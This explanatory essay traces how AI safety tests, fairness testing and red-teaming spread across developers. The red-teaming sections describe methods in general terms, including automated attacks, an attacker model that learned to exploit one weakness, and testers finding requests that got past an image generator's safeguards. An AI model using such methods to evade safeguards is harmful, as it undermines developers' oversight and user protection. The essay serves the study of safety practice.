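# How safety evaluations and red-teaming spread within and between AI developers

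## What safety tests are and what it means for one to spread

AI developers, the research laboratories and technology companies that train AI models, test those models for harmful behaviour before releasing them and often afterwards. Some tests measure whether a chatbot treats groups of people unequally, some whether it will write abuse or dangerous instructions, and some whether it is capable of helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Most started with a single team or a few advocates. Some later became routine across a company and then across the industry, while others shrank or disappeared. Explaining why some tests spread and others did not requires terms from AI testing and from the study of organisations.

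### Evaluations, red-teaming and the documents around them

An evaluation is a planned test that gives an AI system tasks or questions and scores what it does. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network. Its staff build 40 practice networks, each containing a file the model can reach only by exploiting a common security flaw, and let the model try to fetch it. A program checks whether the model returned the right file, and the score is the share of networks on which it succeeded. The developer has decided beforehand that if the model scores 50% or more, it will hold the model back until extra safeguards are ready. The model fetches 14 of the 40 files, or 35%, so the developer goes ahead with the release.

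If the model instead gets ten attempts at each network, and a success on any of them counts, it might fetch 23 files, or 57.5%, and the same rule would stop the release. Both numbers are correct. Real attackers try more than once, so ten attempts may come closer to actual misuse, but they also take more time and computing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of developers' published commitments, treats a test's threshold and its method as separate promises for this sort of reason, since a developer can change one and leave the other alone. Scores also change with the wording of the prompts and the setting of the test, according to earlier research cited in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025). Two companies can therefore learn different things from what they both call the same test.

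The invented test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology, hacking or autonomous action. It is also a release condition, because the developer may release the model only if the result is acceptable. Many evaluations are neither. For example, a developer may measure how often a model repeats stereotypes and publish the result without having decided on any score that would delay a launch.

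Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries, with no fixed list of questions. A red-teamer working on the same model might claim to own the network, or split the break-in into innocent-looking steps, and keep trying until the model helps. The name comes from military exercises and reached AI partly through computer security. Ren and colleagues interviewed people doing this work and found that the term covered searches for security holes, audits for discrimination and searches for harmful output. Red-teaming usually produces a collection of failures, which is harder to set a pass mark for than a percentage is.

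Developers record this in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do in response to the results. Its name varies by developer, for example Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework or Frontier Safety Framework, but Zhu finds that each includes capability thresholds, evaluations to check whether a model has crossed one, and consequences if it has. Twelve developers have published such a framework. A system card, or model card, is published with a particular model and describes the model and reports its test results. In the example, the 50% rule belongs in the framework and the 35% score in the card.

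### From one team's trial to a legal requirement

Saying that a company "has adopted" a test can mean several things, from an engineer experimenting with it to the company having a legal duty to run it. It helps to separate adoption into five steps, using the hacking test as an example.

1. One team tries it. Two engineers write the forty exercises between projects and run them on one model. That is adoption, though only by their team. If both change jobs the following month, the exercises sit in a folder that nobody opens.
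2. It becomes routine. The test now has an owner, a budget and a fixed place in the work, and it survives the engineers' departure. A reorganisation can still break up the team that owns it.
3. It becomes a release condition. Executives agree to the 50% mark. A week before a launch a later model scores 55%, and they grant an exception or move the mark to 70%. The test still runs, but it no longer stops anything.
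4. Other organisations copy it. A rival hires one of the engineers and rebuilds the exercises, perhaps ten of them instead of forty, and perhaps with no mark at all.
5. A rule requires it. A regulator orders every large developer to test for hacking ability. Some meet the order with an easier test, and a later government may withdraw it.

The order is not fixed. A rival may copy a test that never became routine at the company where it began, and a law may require companies to start a practice that none of them has tried. A practice counts as a standard once most comparable organisations follow it, or are expected or required to, but a standard may still demand little. Among the rules now in force, Zhu describes a European Union code of practice that requires its signatories to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, and a California law that requires large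 developers to publish a framework and justify any material change within thirty days. These particular duties concern the framework document, so a developer can meet them and still choose a weak hacking test.

Agreement in principle is a poor guide to any of the five steps. Ren and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of leading experts agreed that laboratories building highly capable AI should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits and use external red teams. Such broad agreement among experts can hardly explain why some tests spread and others did not.

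### Why a practice spreads

The standard account of how new practices travel comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, drew on some 3,000 publications about everything from seed corn to contraception. He defined an innovation as an idea, practice or object that people perceive as new, and traced differences in the speed of adoption largely to five attributes, all of them as potential adopters see them:

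- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces.
- Compatibility is its fit with the adopters' values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, and it slows adoption where the other four speed it up.
- Trialability is how far people can test it on a small scale. In a 1943 study of Iowa farmers, every adopter of hybrid seed corn had begun with a partial trial.
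- Observability is how easily others can see the results. Californians who installed solar panels typically showed them to about six acquaintances.

The hacking test does well on some of these and badly on others. A team can try it on one model with little effort, and it suits a company that already measures what its models can do. Its advantage is harder to see, because nobody hears about a break-in that the test prevented, while everyone at the company notices a delayed launch. Publishing the scores shows people that the company tests its models, but not what harm the testing prevented.

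Rogers also found that most people judge an innovation much more by the opinions of peers who already use it than by scientific studies. If AI developers behave the same way, an engineer who changes employers may do more to spread a test than a paper showing its value.

An innovation often changes as it spreads. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who described the unusual ways he used a weed spray, but Rogers just ticked "adopter" on his questionnaire. Researchers began to study the changes that users make to an innovation as they adopt it, which they called re-invention, only in the 1970s. Anyone who compares AI developers by ticking a box for "red-teaming" risks overlooking such changes too.

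Rogers distinguished five stages in how an organisation takes up a new practice. Staff put a problem on the agenda, match it with a possible solution, adapt the solution and the organisation to each other, and work out what the new practice means as more people use it. Finally, the practice becomes so ordinary that it loses its separate identity, a stage he called routinizing. He warned that an organisation can drop a practice even then, and that the process can move backwards when unforeseen problems appear. The evidence for the sequence was thin, consisting of about a dozen studies. One of them followed three innovations in eighteen American cities and counties. It found the expected order when the innovation came from outside, but muddled and overlapping stages when it originated within the organisation. Safety tests that a developer's own staff invented are therefore unlikely to move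 neatly through the five stages.

Rogers reported that weak central control and few formal rules help an organisation's staff to propose innovations but make it difficult to put them into use. If so, a loosely run research laboratory might produce many tests but make few of them routine. Innovations can also fail when they are rushed. In December 1974, Santa Clara County in California launched a telephone-a-bus service for all its 1.2 million or so residents at once. The county received about 50,000 calls on the first day and had fewer than 75 vehicles, when meeting its target waiting time would have taken at least 210. It gave up nearly the whole scheme the following May. A rule requiring every developer to run a difficult test by a fixed date could run into similar problems.

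Rogers mostly studied adopters who adopted something because it looked useful to them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so similar, and looked for the answer in the state and the professions more than in market competition. They described three processes. Coercive pressure comes from laws and from less formal demands by bodies whose approval an organisation needs. Mimetic change is imitation under uncertainty, as when a developer that cannot tell which biology test is informative uses the one that a respected rival uses. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and idea of good work to whichever company employs them.

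Powell (2023), looking back in a lecture with the same title, restricted the theory to settings where fierce competition is not already selecting organisations by performance. The theory may still apply to AI developers because, although they compete very hard, they do so on ability, price and speed. Few customers could tell which of two models had gone through the better biology test, so competition probably does little to sort good safety tests from bad ones, and developers can still adopt tests by imitation. Powell also criticised the 1983 article for lacking an equally developed account of how established practices decline, and for leaving open when a practice can spread widely without becoming established. Both gaps matter for understanding safety tests that lapse.

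Two developers may have matching tests because they obeyed the same regulator, hired from the same small pool of specialists, or copied each other, so similarity alone does not show which process was at work. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research in this tradition, adds that many empirical studies treated similarity as a cause of diffusion, although in the original theory it is a possible result.

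### When the policy and the work come apart

Organisations that look alike on paper may work differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures) from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt structures society considers proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structures improve the work. Where the structures would interfere with the work, organisations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers inspect less, goals become vague and performance figures disappear from view. Hospitals, in one of their examples, treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, which is true of AI safety.

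Safety tests fit awkwardly into this theory because they are themselves a form of inspection. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations dependent on outside approval would turn inspection into ceremony, because a real inspection can uncover facts that damage their standing. A developer that depends on such approval has a reason to test, since outsiders expect it, and a reason to prefer tests that will not embarrass it. This need not involve cheating. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith that such ceremonies generate "in no way fraudulent", and thought it might even be the best way to get people to do their best under contradictory demands.

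Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, widened the concept of decoupling to include organisations that do what their policies promise but still don't get the result they wanted. Researchers call this means-ends decoupling, and they call the older kind, in which the work departs from the policy, policy-practice decoupling. Ren and colleagues apply both to red-teaming. A company may announce a safety policy without the practices to match, or it may faithfully follow a red-teaming procedure that has become a formality and misses the real risks. With the hacking test, policy-practice decoupling would mean that staff skip it for a minor update although the framework promises it for every model. Means-ends decoupling would mean that they run it every time, but on forty flaws that attackers stopped using years ago. An inspector who checked the test records would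 catch the skipped run but could easily miss that the flaws were outdated.

A gap doesn't prove bad intent either. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were deliberate and others emerged without a plan.

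### What documents and interviews can show

Most public evidence about testing consists of documents and interviews. In a safety framework, a developer declares what it will do, and in a system card, it reports what it found in one model at one time. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next and classified what happened to each. This is good evidence of what developers promised, but it cannot establish whether they kept those promises. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different versions of what appears to be the same document.

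Interviews give a closer view of the work, from the people who do it. A red-teamer can recount what happened to a warning after it reached a manager, which a system card is unlikely to include. Much depends on who agrees to talk. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it. They recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. More than half had less than a year's experience. People who recommend one another may have similar views, and junior testers are seldom present when executives decide on a release. Interviewees also misremember events, and Rogers listed reliance on recall as a weakness of diffusion research generally.

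Neither source shows directly how often a test runs or whether it changes a decision. The 35% in the invented system card could equally come from a developer that runs the exercises on every version and would have held the model back at 50%, or from one that ran them once, after fixing the launch date. Telling the two apart would take dated records of every run, and preferably a case in which a bad score delayed or altered a release. Developers have little reason to share this evidence because, as Ren and colleagues point out, red-teaming results can hurt a company's reputation. Interviews that agree with a published policy help only somewhat, because staff in a large company may know what other teams do only from reading the policy.

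## Fairness testing: from volunteers to assigned work

Fairness testing checks whether an AI system gives systematically worse results to some groups of people than to others. It is the best-documented case of a test spreading inside companies, because researchers have been interviewing employees about it since 2019.

Fairness testing can involve several calculations, and their results can conflict. Suppose a company builds a model to pick job applicants for interviews and tests it on 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 30 women are qualified. The model picks 48 men and 24 women, all of them qualified. One measure, disparate impact, compares the share of each group that the model picks, which is 48% of the men and 24% of the women. The women's rate is half the men's, so a company that required it to be at least 80% of the men's would reject the model. Another measure, equal opportunity,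 counts only qualified applicants. The model picks 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it treats men and women equally by this measure. Software can calculate both figures in seconds, but someone at the company has to decide which one matters.

### Whom the researchers asked

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It covers responsible AI, the name companies give to work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. Deng, Balayn and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new studies. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, two thirds of them since the start of 2023.

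Most of these studies (106) used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 included surveys and 26 included workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. The evidence is therefore mostly what employees chose to tell researchers. Only nine studies had participants from Asia, which makes Ren and colleagues' interviews with Chinese red-teamers unusual.

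Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria. But they do not flatter the industry or the literature, citing more than 120 studies as evidence for each of the two largest obstacles, far more than for any single sign of progress.

### From chance discoveries to procedures

In studies published up to about 2022, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one usually did so after a public complaint, or because one colleague kept pressing for it. Developers came across biases by accident, or began checking after a casual chat at work. Some employers told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of searching for harmful biases. Even in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where rules on discrimination and privacy already applied, companies often listed fairness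 testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Researchers who published from 2023 on found that fairness work had become more organised. Companies had created jobs for responsible-AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. In a 2025 study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, Jessie Smith and colleagues found that fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines and found practical ways to get round obstacles in their companies. Gianmario Voria and colleagues found in 2024 that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools. Others found teams asking about bias at the start of a project, while they were still deciding what the model should do. Researchers in 2019 had found that teams often neglected fairness at that stage.

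Free software probably helped. Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool let a developer examine how a model treats different groups. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of such toolkits until a researcher showed them one, but by the later studies many already used them and some had adapted them to their own products. A developer can easily try a toolkit on one model, and participants praised the toolkits for saving them from programming everything from scratch. These attributes, trialability and low complexity, are among those Rogers linked to fast adoption.

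Fairness checklists also spread, and teams changed them along the way. In 2020 researchers found that these checklists were rarely part of daily work. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items on a fairness checklist and fitting them into their existing tools and routines. Rogers called this re-invention. It probably explains why people kept using the lists, but it also means that two teams with nominally the same checklist may be checking different things.

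Record-keeping came closest to becoming part of someone's job. Before about 2022, staff often wrote down little about how they had built or tested a model, and any records they kept were on their own initiative. Later studies describe designated employees who record test results and collect users' reports of failures in internal databases. For some, good documentation of model evaluations counts towards their performance targets. Deng and colleagues report such targets only for documentation, not for running fairness tests or acting on the results. Because the records are internal, they could grow even while developers published fewer bias results in model cards.

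A few companies seem to have made fairness testing a condition of release. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at work, nearly all of them at large technology companies. One interviewee described a review committee that sets a minimum standard products must meet before they ship. Another said that responsible-AI teams have to argue less for their work because of internal policies.

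### Changed practice or changed interviewees

It is unclear how much of this reflects a change in what companies do, because the contrast for fairness testing is based on a small part of the 161 studies. Deng and colleagues cite eight studies for the finding that many participants had never done fairness testing, and seven for the finding that many companies now have established procedures. Smith and Voria each led two of those seven, and another is about people red-teaming language models, which is a different activity from fairness testing.

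The later researchers also asked different people. Smith and colleagues' participants specialised in fairness, and a company that employs a fairness specialist is much more likely than others to have a fairness procedure. Similarly, Marie Oldfield found in 2024 that a larger share of survey respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, but the two surveys differed in design and recruitment. Still, researchers could recruit so many specialists only because companies had created the jobs. Those new jobs are solid evidence of change, though the interviews are much weaker evidence of how many products companies test for fairness.

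Interviewing the same people twice avoids the sampling problem. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, asked AI developers how they handled decisions in which they saw reasonable arguments on both sides. Vaast held 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023, and Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part both times. These 26 perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, regardless of their experience in responsible AI. But they were also three years further into their careers, which may have affected their views, and they described awareness, which doesn't necessarily lead developers to run fairness tests.

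Volunteers did not disappear after 2023. Of the 22 advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed, only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their work. Duran and colleagues set out to find advocates, so their sample is as one-sided as Smith's, but in the opposite direction. Sixteen of the 22 worked at the same company as two of the authors, who are at Microsoft. Even so, a company can clearly have both a formal review process and staff who volunteer to make it work.

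*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. A small minority described a mandatory impact assessment at the start of product development, with a committee to review any use that the assessment marked as sensitive. Most described informal work that depended on persuasion. The study was published in the later period, but its findings resemble those from the earlier one, which suggests that the change was slow and uneven and at most half complete by 2023.

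Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Fairness testing became routine at some older technology companies, but it may not have become routine at these developers. At startups, for example, staff often recognise the need to check for bias, but the pressure to survive leaves them little time for it.

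### Tests that staff cannot interpret

Having a procedure doesn't ensure that people carry it out well. More than 120 of the studies found that staff, including those with responsible-AI duties, often lacked the expertise or training for the work. Interviewees in several studies, the latest from 2025, did not understand a basic distinction in fairness testing, the one between disparate impact and equal opportunity. In the hiring example, they could have run a toolkit and received one failing score and one perfect score without knowing how to interpret them.

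Some of the resulting mistakes look like careful work. In a 2022 study, participants who considered sex a sensitive characteristic deleted it from the data to remove bias. This often fails, because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a women's college on a CV. It also makes the bias harder to measure. A 2023 study found that developers ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their product, then cited the results as proof of fairness. This is means-ends decoupling, in which staff follow a procedure but miss its purpose. An auditor who asked only whether these teams tested their models would have counted them as adopters.

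Generative AI makes fairness testing harder. A program can count the hiring model's yes-or-no decisions, but a chatbot may write anything about anyone, and staff struggle to say what a fair answer would be, or even which groups it might affect. Many existing toolkits suit models that sort people into categories and are of limited help with conversations. They also examine a model's results and do little for earlier stages, such as collecting and labelling the data, where much of the bias can enter.

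Many researchers recommend training, both at university and on the job. That should help with the mistakes above, since a person can learn the difference between two measures in an afternoon. It is less clear that training would lead people to agree on which measure to use. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. They found that people with genuine ethical commitments still reached different judgements, because their professions and institutions had taught them to notice different problems. For instance, some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Developers who decide whether to use such features are deciding what counts as evidence, and they may do so long before anyone tests the system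 for fairness. Similarly, in the hiring example, somebody had to define "qualified" before the test began.

### Launches, numbers and reorganisations

The other obstacle that more than 120 studies describe is a lack of support from the organisation. In papers from *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) through to 2025, interviewees at companies have reported that product development gets the time, money and staff first. Ali and colleagues give the closest account of how this works from day to day.

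Few of their interviewees met open hostility. Engineers often said they were happy to help but then ran out of time. Senior leaders set launch dates, and product managers controlled the budget and schedule, so fairness teams had to ask them for time to run tests and money to relabel datasets. Teams often asked for advice only after training the model, when a serious problem meant a delay or a rushed fix. Early consultations went better, but most companies did not require them. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

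Advocates learned to avoid the argument by describing fairness work in other terms. One told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offered to help it build a better product. Some of Duran and colleagues' interviewees likewise talked about good design, or asked a team to imagine what might go wrong within a year. This approach gets tests done, but it works less well in the difficult cases, where making a product fairer doesn't also improve its quality.

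Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and wanted fairness work justified in the same terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was assigned to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to show this. Engineers asked the fairness staff what score they had to reach, whether 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. Deng and colleagues nevertheless found that legal requirements and customer demand can win resources for fairness work where appeals to ethics fail. Numbers sometimes help advocates too. One of Duran and colleagues' interviewees showed executives a table with 50 rows, all of them red, and found that this made them ask for improvement.

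Reorganisations can also end a test that depends on one person's good relations with an engineering team, because either may be moved. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. This is a tiny sample of personal contacts, but it suggests that few people elsewhere in a company may notice when such a team is lost.

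The remaining obstacle is the risk to the person who speaks up. A man who started the AI ethics work at his company left it because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, without seniority or protection. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study presented a business case to an executive, who took it as an accusation that the technology was racist.

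To protect themselves, some advocates in both studies concentrated on sympathetic teams and gave up on indifferent ones. That is sensible for a volunteer with limited time, but it means that the teams least interested in fairness may be the least likely to have anyone test their products. This is the strongest argument for a mandatory review. Most of the interviewees who had seen a mandatory review approved of it. Others worried about box-ticking, though some added that even a checklist can bring a problem to an expert's attention.

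### When a company breaks up the team

A dedicated team solves some of these problems, but a company can abolish it. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, as the journalists Schiffer and Newton reported in 2023 and *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* briefly describes. The company defended the decision by saying that it had broken up the central team and moved individual members into product teams. This explanation leaves open who took over the work of those who lost their jobs, and whether those who moved kept the same duties.

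The company's explanation has some merit. In Rogers's account, a fully routine practice loses its separate identity, so a company where every product team tests its own models might have little need for a central team. A specialist who sits with the engineers can also raise a problem before they train the model, which is when Ali and colleagues' interviewees had the most success. Deng and colleagues themselves recommend building responsible-AI work into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions.

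They also recommend clear responsibility, dedicated staff and a way to raise concerns with someone more senior. Dispersing a team can remove all three. There may be no one left to maintain the shared checklist or notice that several products have the same flaw. Specialists who move also need more authority, because the manager who wants to launch on time may now be their boss.

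## Red-teaming: from security teams to AI developers

Fairness testing mostly began with volunteers who had to persuade their colleagues to adopt it. Red-teaming had an easier start at Microsoft, which already employed people to attack its own software. Other AI developers took it up in 2022 and changed it considerably. By 2024 the term covered both months of work by invited scientists and half-hour sessions at a hacker convention.

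### From war games to Microsoft

By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that played the Soviet Union, while a blue team played the United States. The military wanted someone to think like the enemy and find the flaws in a plan before the enemy did. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying idea back several centuries, to warfare and religion. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer-security specialists later adopted the military's method and simulated break-ins to test an organisation's defences.

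Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first looked for ordinary security holes and for altered inputs that a model would misclassify. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and the company began building far more AI products. The team increasingly tested for harmful output, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, as well as for security holes. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

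The link from computer security to AI is therefore well documented inside Microsoft, but the evidence that red-teaming spread from Microsoft to the other developers is much weaker. Microsoft's team was four years old when DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first red-teaming work, but that doesn't show that they copied it, and two of the three described different origins for their work.

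### Three versions in 2022

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case and Microsoft's admission that it had made a "critical oversight". The paper argues that writing tests by hand is too slow and expensive to catch enough of these oversights. The researchers instead used one language model to write questions for the chatbot under test, and a classifier (a program trained to label text) to mark the offensive answers.

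The questioning model's half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained it by rewarding it whenever it drew an offensive reply, which raised the rate to over 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". It had found one weakness and kept exploiting it, which shows that a model can have a high success rate while testing only a narrow range of questions.

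The classifier was trained to recognize offensive language using Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a 2021 dataset of conversations in which paid workers tried to make chatbots say offensive things. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the same dataset as one of its closest precedents. Both developers thus took the term "red-teaming" from security, but much of their method from chatbot research.

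Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to attack a chatbot by trying to make it behave badly. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used the attacks to test its models and used the workers' choices to train safer ones.

The researchers compared four kinds of model at three sizes. Models trained to give the answers people prefer became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. A system that drafted sixteen replies and offered only the least harmful ones was the hardest to attack at every size. It often stayed harmless by being evasive, which would make it a poor assistant.

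Using a crowd had drawbacks. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template to turn out many nearly identical attempts, because the main recruiting platform paid by the task and rewarded speed. No one tested whether the models would write harmful code, although their training data included some code. Anthropic's staff, experimenting informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the workers' 38,961 attempts.

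Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they had done this "in isolation", but their paper records several contacts with other organisations. Ethan Perez, the first author of DeepMind's paper, had joined Anthropic and helped frame and present the new paper. Gretchen Krueger, who commented on drafts, was a co-author of OpenAI's account of the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2. The researchers also asked people at three companies that were deploying language models whether to publish the attacks, and consulted specialists in handling abusive material online about protecting the workers. DiMaggio and Powell expected practices to spread through professional ties of this kind. Perez's move probably explains less than it appears to, since the paper credits Perez with work on the writing and not the experiments.

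OpenAI chose red-teamers for their expertise. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2 before its release, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the testers found a category of requests that got past the safeguards against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before launch. The paper traces the practice to earlier risk assessments of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex models, which suggests that it grew partly from work inside the company.

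A year later, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts about GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI called this "expert red teaming" and mentioned that others had used language models to attack language models, as DeepMind had done. By 2024, Ahmad and colleagues were citing both DeepMind's and Anthropic's papers. Publication had evidently made each developer's method known to the others, though none simply adopted another's.

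### A contest and a free toolkit

In August 2023 members of the public could red-team models from several developers at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The convention's AI Village, a community interested in AI security, hosted the event, which its organisers announced as the largest public exercise of its kind. One of the organisers, Rumman Chowdhury, had co-written Twitter's announcement of a contest to find algorithmic bias in 2021, so the idea of inviting the public to look for failures had already appeared in fairness work.

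Feffer and colleagues report that each attendee could complete only one task. They found that people working under time limits, at live events or as crowdworkers, tend to look for failures they can produce quickly, which may leave more complicated risks untested. The contest probably did more to show people what red-teaming was than to establish how safe any model was. In Rogers's terms, it made the practice easy to try and observe.

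About two months later, a US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. The timing is weak evidence that DEF CON influenced the order, especially since leading developers had already pledged to the White House that they would red-team their models.

Microsoft also helped spread red-teaming by giving away its tools. *PyRIT* (2024) introduces the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, a program that Microsoft's team developed while running its own red-teaming operations. The toolkit supplies test prompts, creates variations on them, sends them to a model and scores the replies. The team needed it because the company was launching more AI products than staff could test by hand. The toolkit also includes attack methods from published research, so a small company can run them without reproducing each paper.

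PyRIT's free availability doesn't prove adoption, and the figures for its use come from Microsoft and don't quite agree. The toolkit's creators mention more than 100 operations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing a few months later, count just over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Perhaps one total refers to products and the other to operations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against using the toolkit to replace people. A program can judge fairly well whether a reply contains hate speech, but judging whether medical advice is dangerous takes a doctor. In some tests, the team examined replies to users in distress, such as people who have lost a relative or talk of self-harm. The team is working with psychologists and other specialists on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

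### Who has to act on the findings

At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the team that builds the product fixes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video service that used an outdated component, which could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Computer security teams usually divide the work this way, and it goes smoothly when the fault is obvious to everyone.

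Harmful output is harder to hand over in this way. In another operation, the red team tested an image generator for gender bias by requesting scenes, such as one with a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender. It generated 50 images for each request and labelled the people by hand. These labels can be used to count how many of the secretaries are women, but a product team may reasonably ask what number would be acceptable. Fairness staff at other companies struggled to answer when engineers asked them for a pass mark. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that such harms are subjective and need a detailed policy. The red team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of harm.

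A central team like this avoids some of the drawbacks of scattering specialists among product teams, but it may not have the power to stop a launch when it finds a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain who decides which products the team will test, or what happens if a product team leaves a serious problem unfixed. They give more detail on Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft language models. The red team attacked the models, the developers made repairs, and the red team attacked again. Repeating the attack matters because a repair may fail or create a new problem.

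Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has the narrower task of looking mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. Feffer and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which national-security specialists tested Claude 2 with fewer limits on time and computing than crowdworkers had. Anthropic kept the details private and started a trial scheme for disclosing vulnerabilities to the organisations that needed to know.

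This work concerns the model itself, so the results matter to every product that uses it. The company's leaders, rather than any single product team, have to decide whether to retrain the model, add safeguards or delay release. Because Anthropic has a safety framework, its red team's findings should influence release decisions more directly than a list of faults for a product team to repair would. It is less clear who asks the team to test a particular model, or who checks that a fix has worked.

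OpenAI's work with outside experts shows how a single red-teaming exercise can have lasting effects. OpenAI staff choose the first areas to test based on what they expect the model to be able to do, then recruit people who know those areas. They also choose which version the testers see. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing the finished product shows what users will encounter, but if it is already on sale, the failures testers are looking for could already harm users.

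Afterwards, OpenAI's staff decide whether each troubling reply breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, outside testers found weaknesses involving misleading pictures, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used some of their requests as examples, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a classifier to check whether the system refused each request or made it safe. OpenAI can easily repeat such a test on later versions without bringing the experts back. However, the test mostly catches failures similar to those already found, so it cannot replace further red-teaming.

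These accounts describe how the three companies worked between 2022 and 2024. Their models and products have since changed a great deal, and the teams may well divide the work differently in 2026.

### One name for different work

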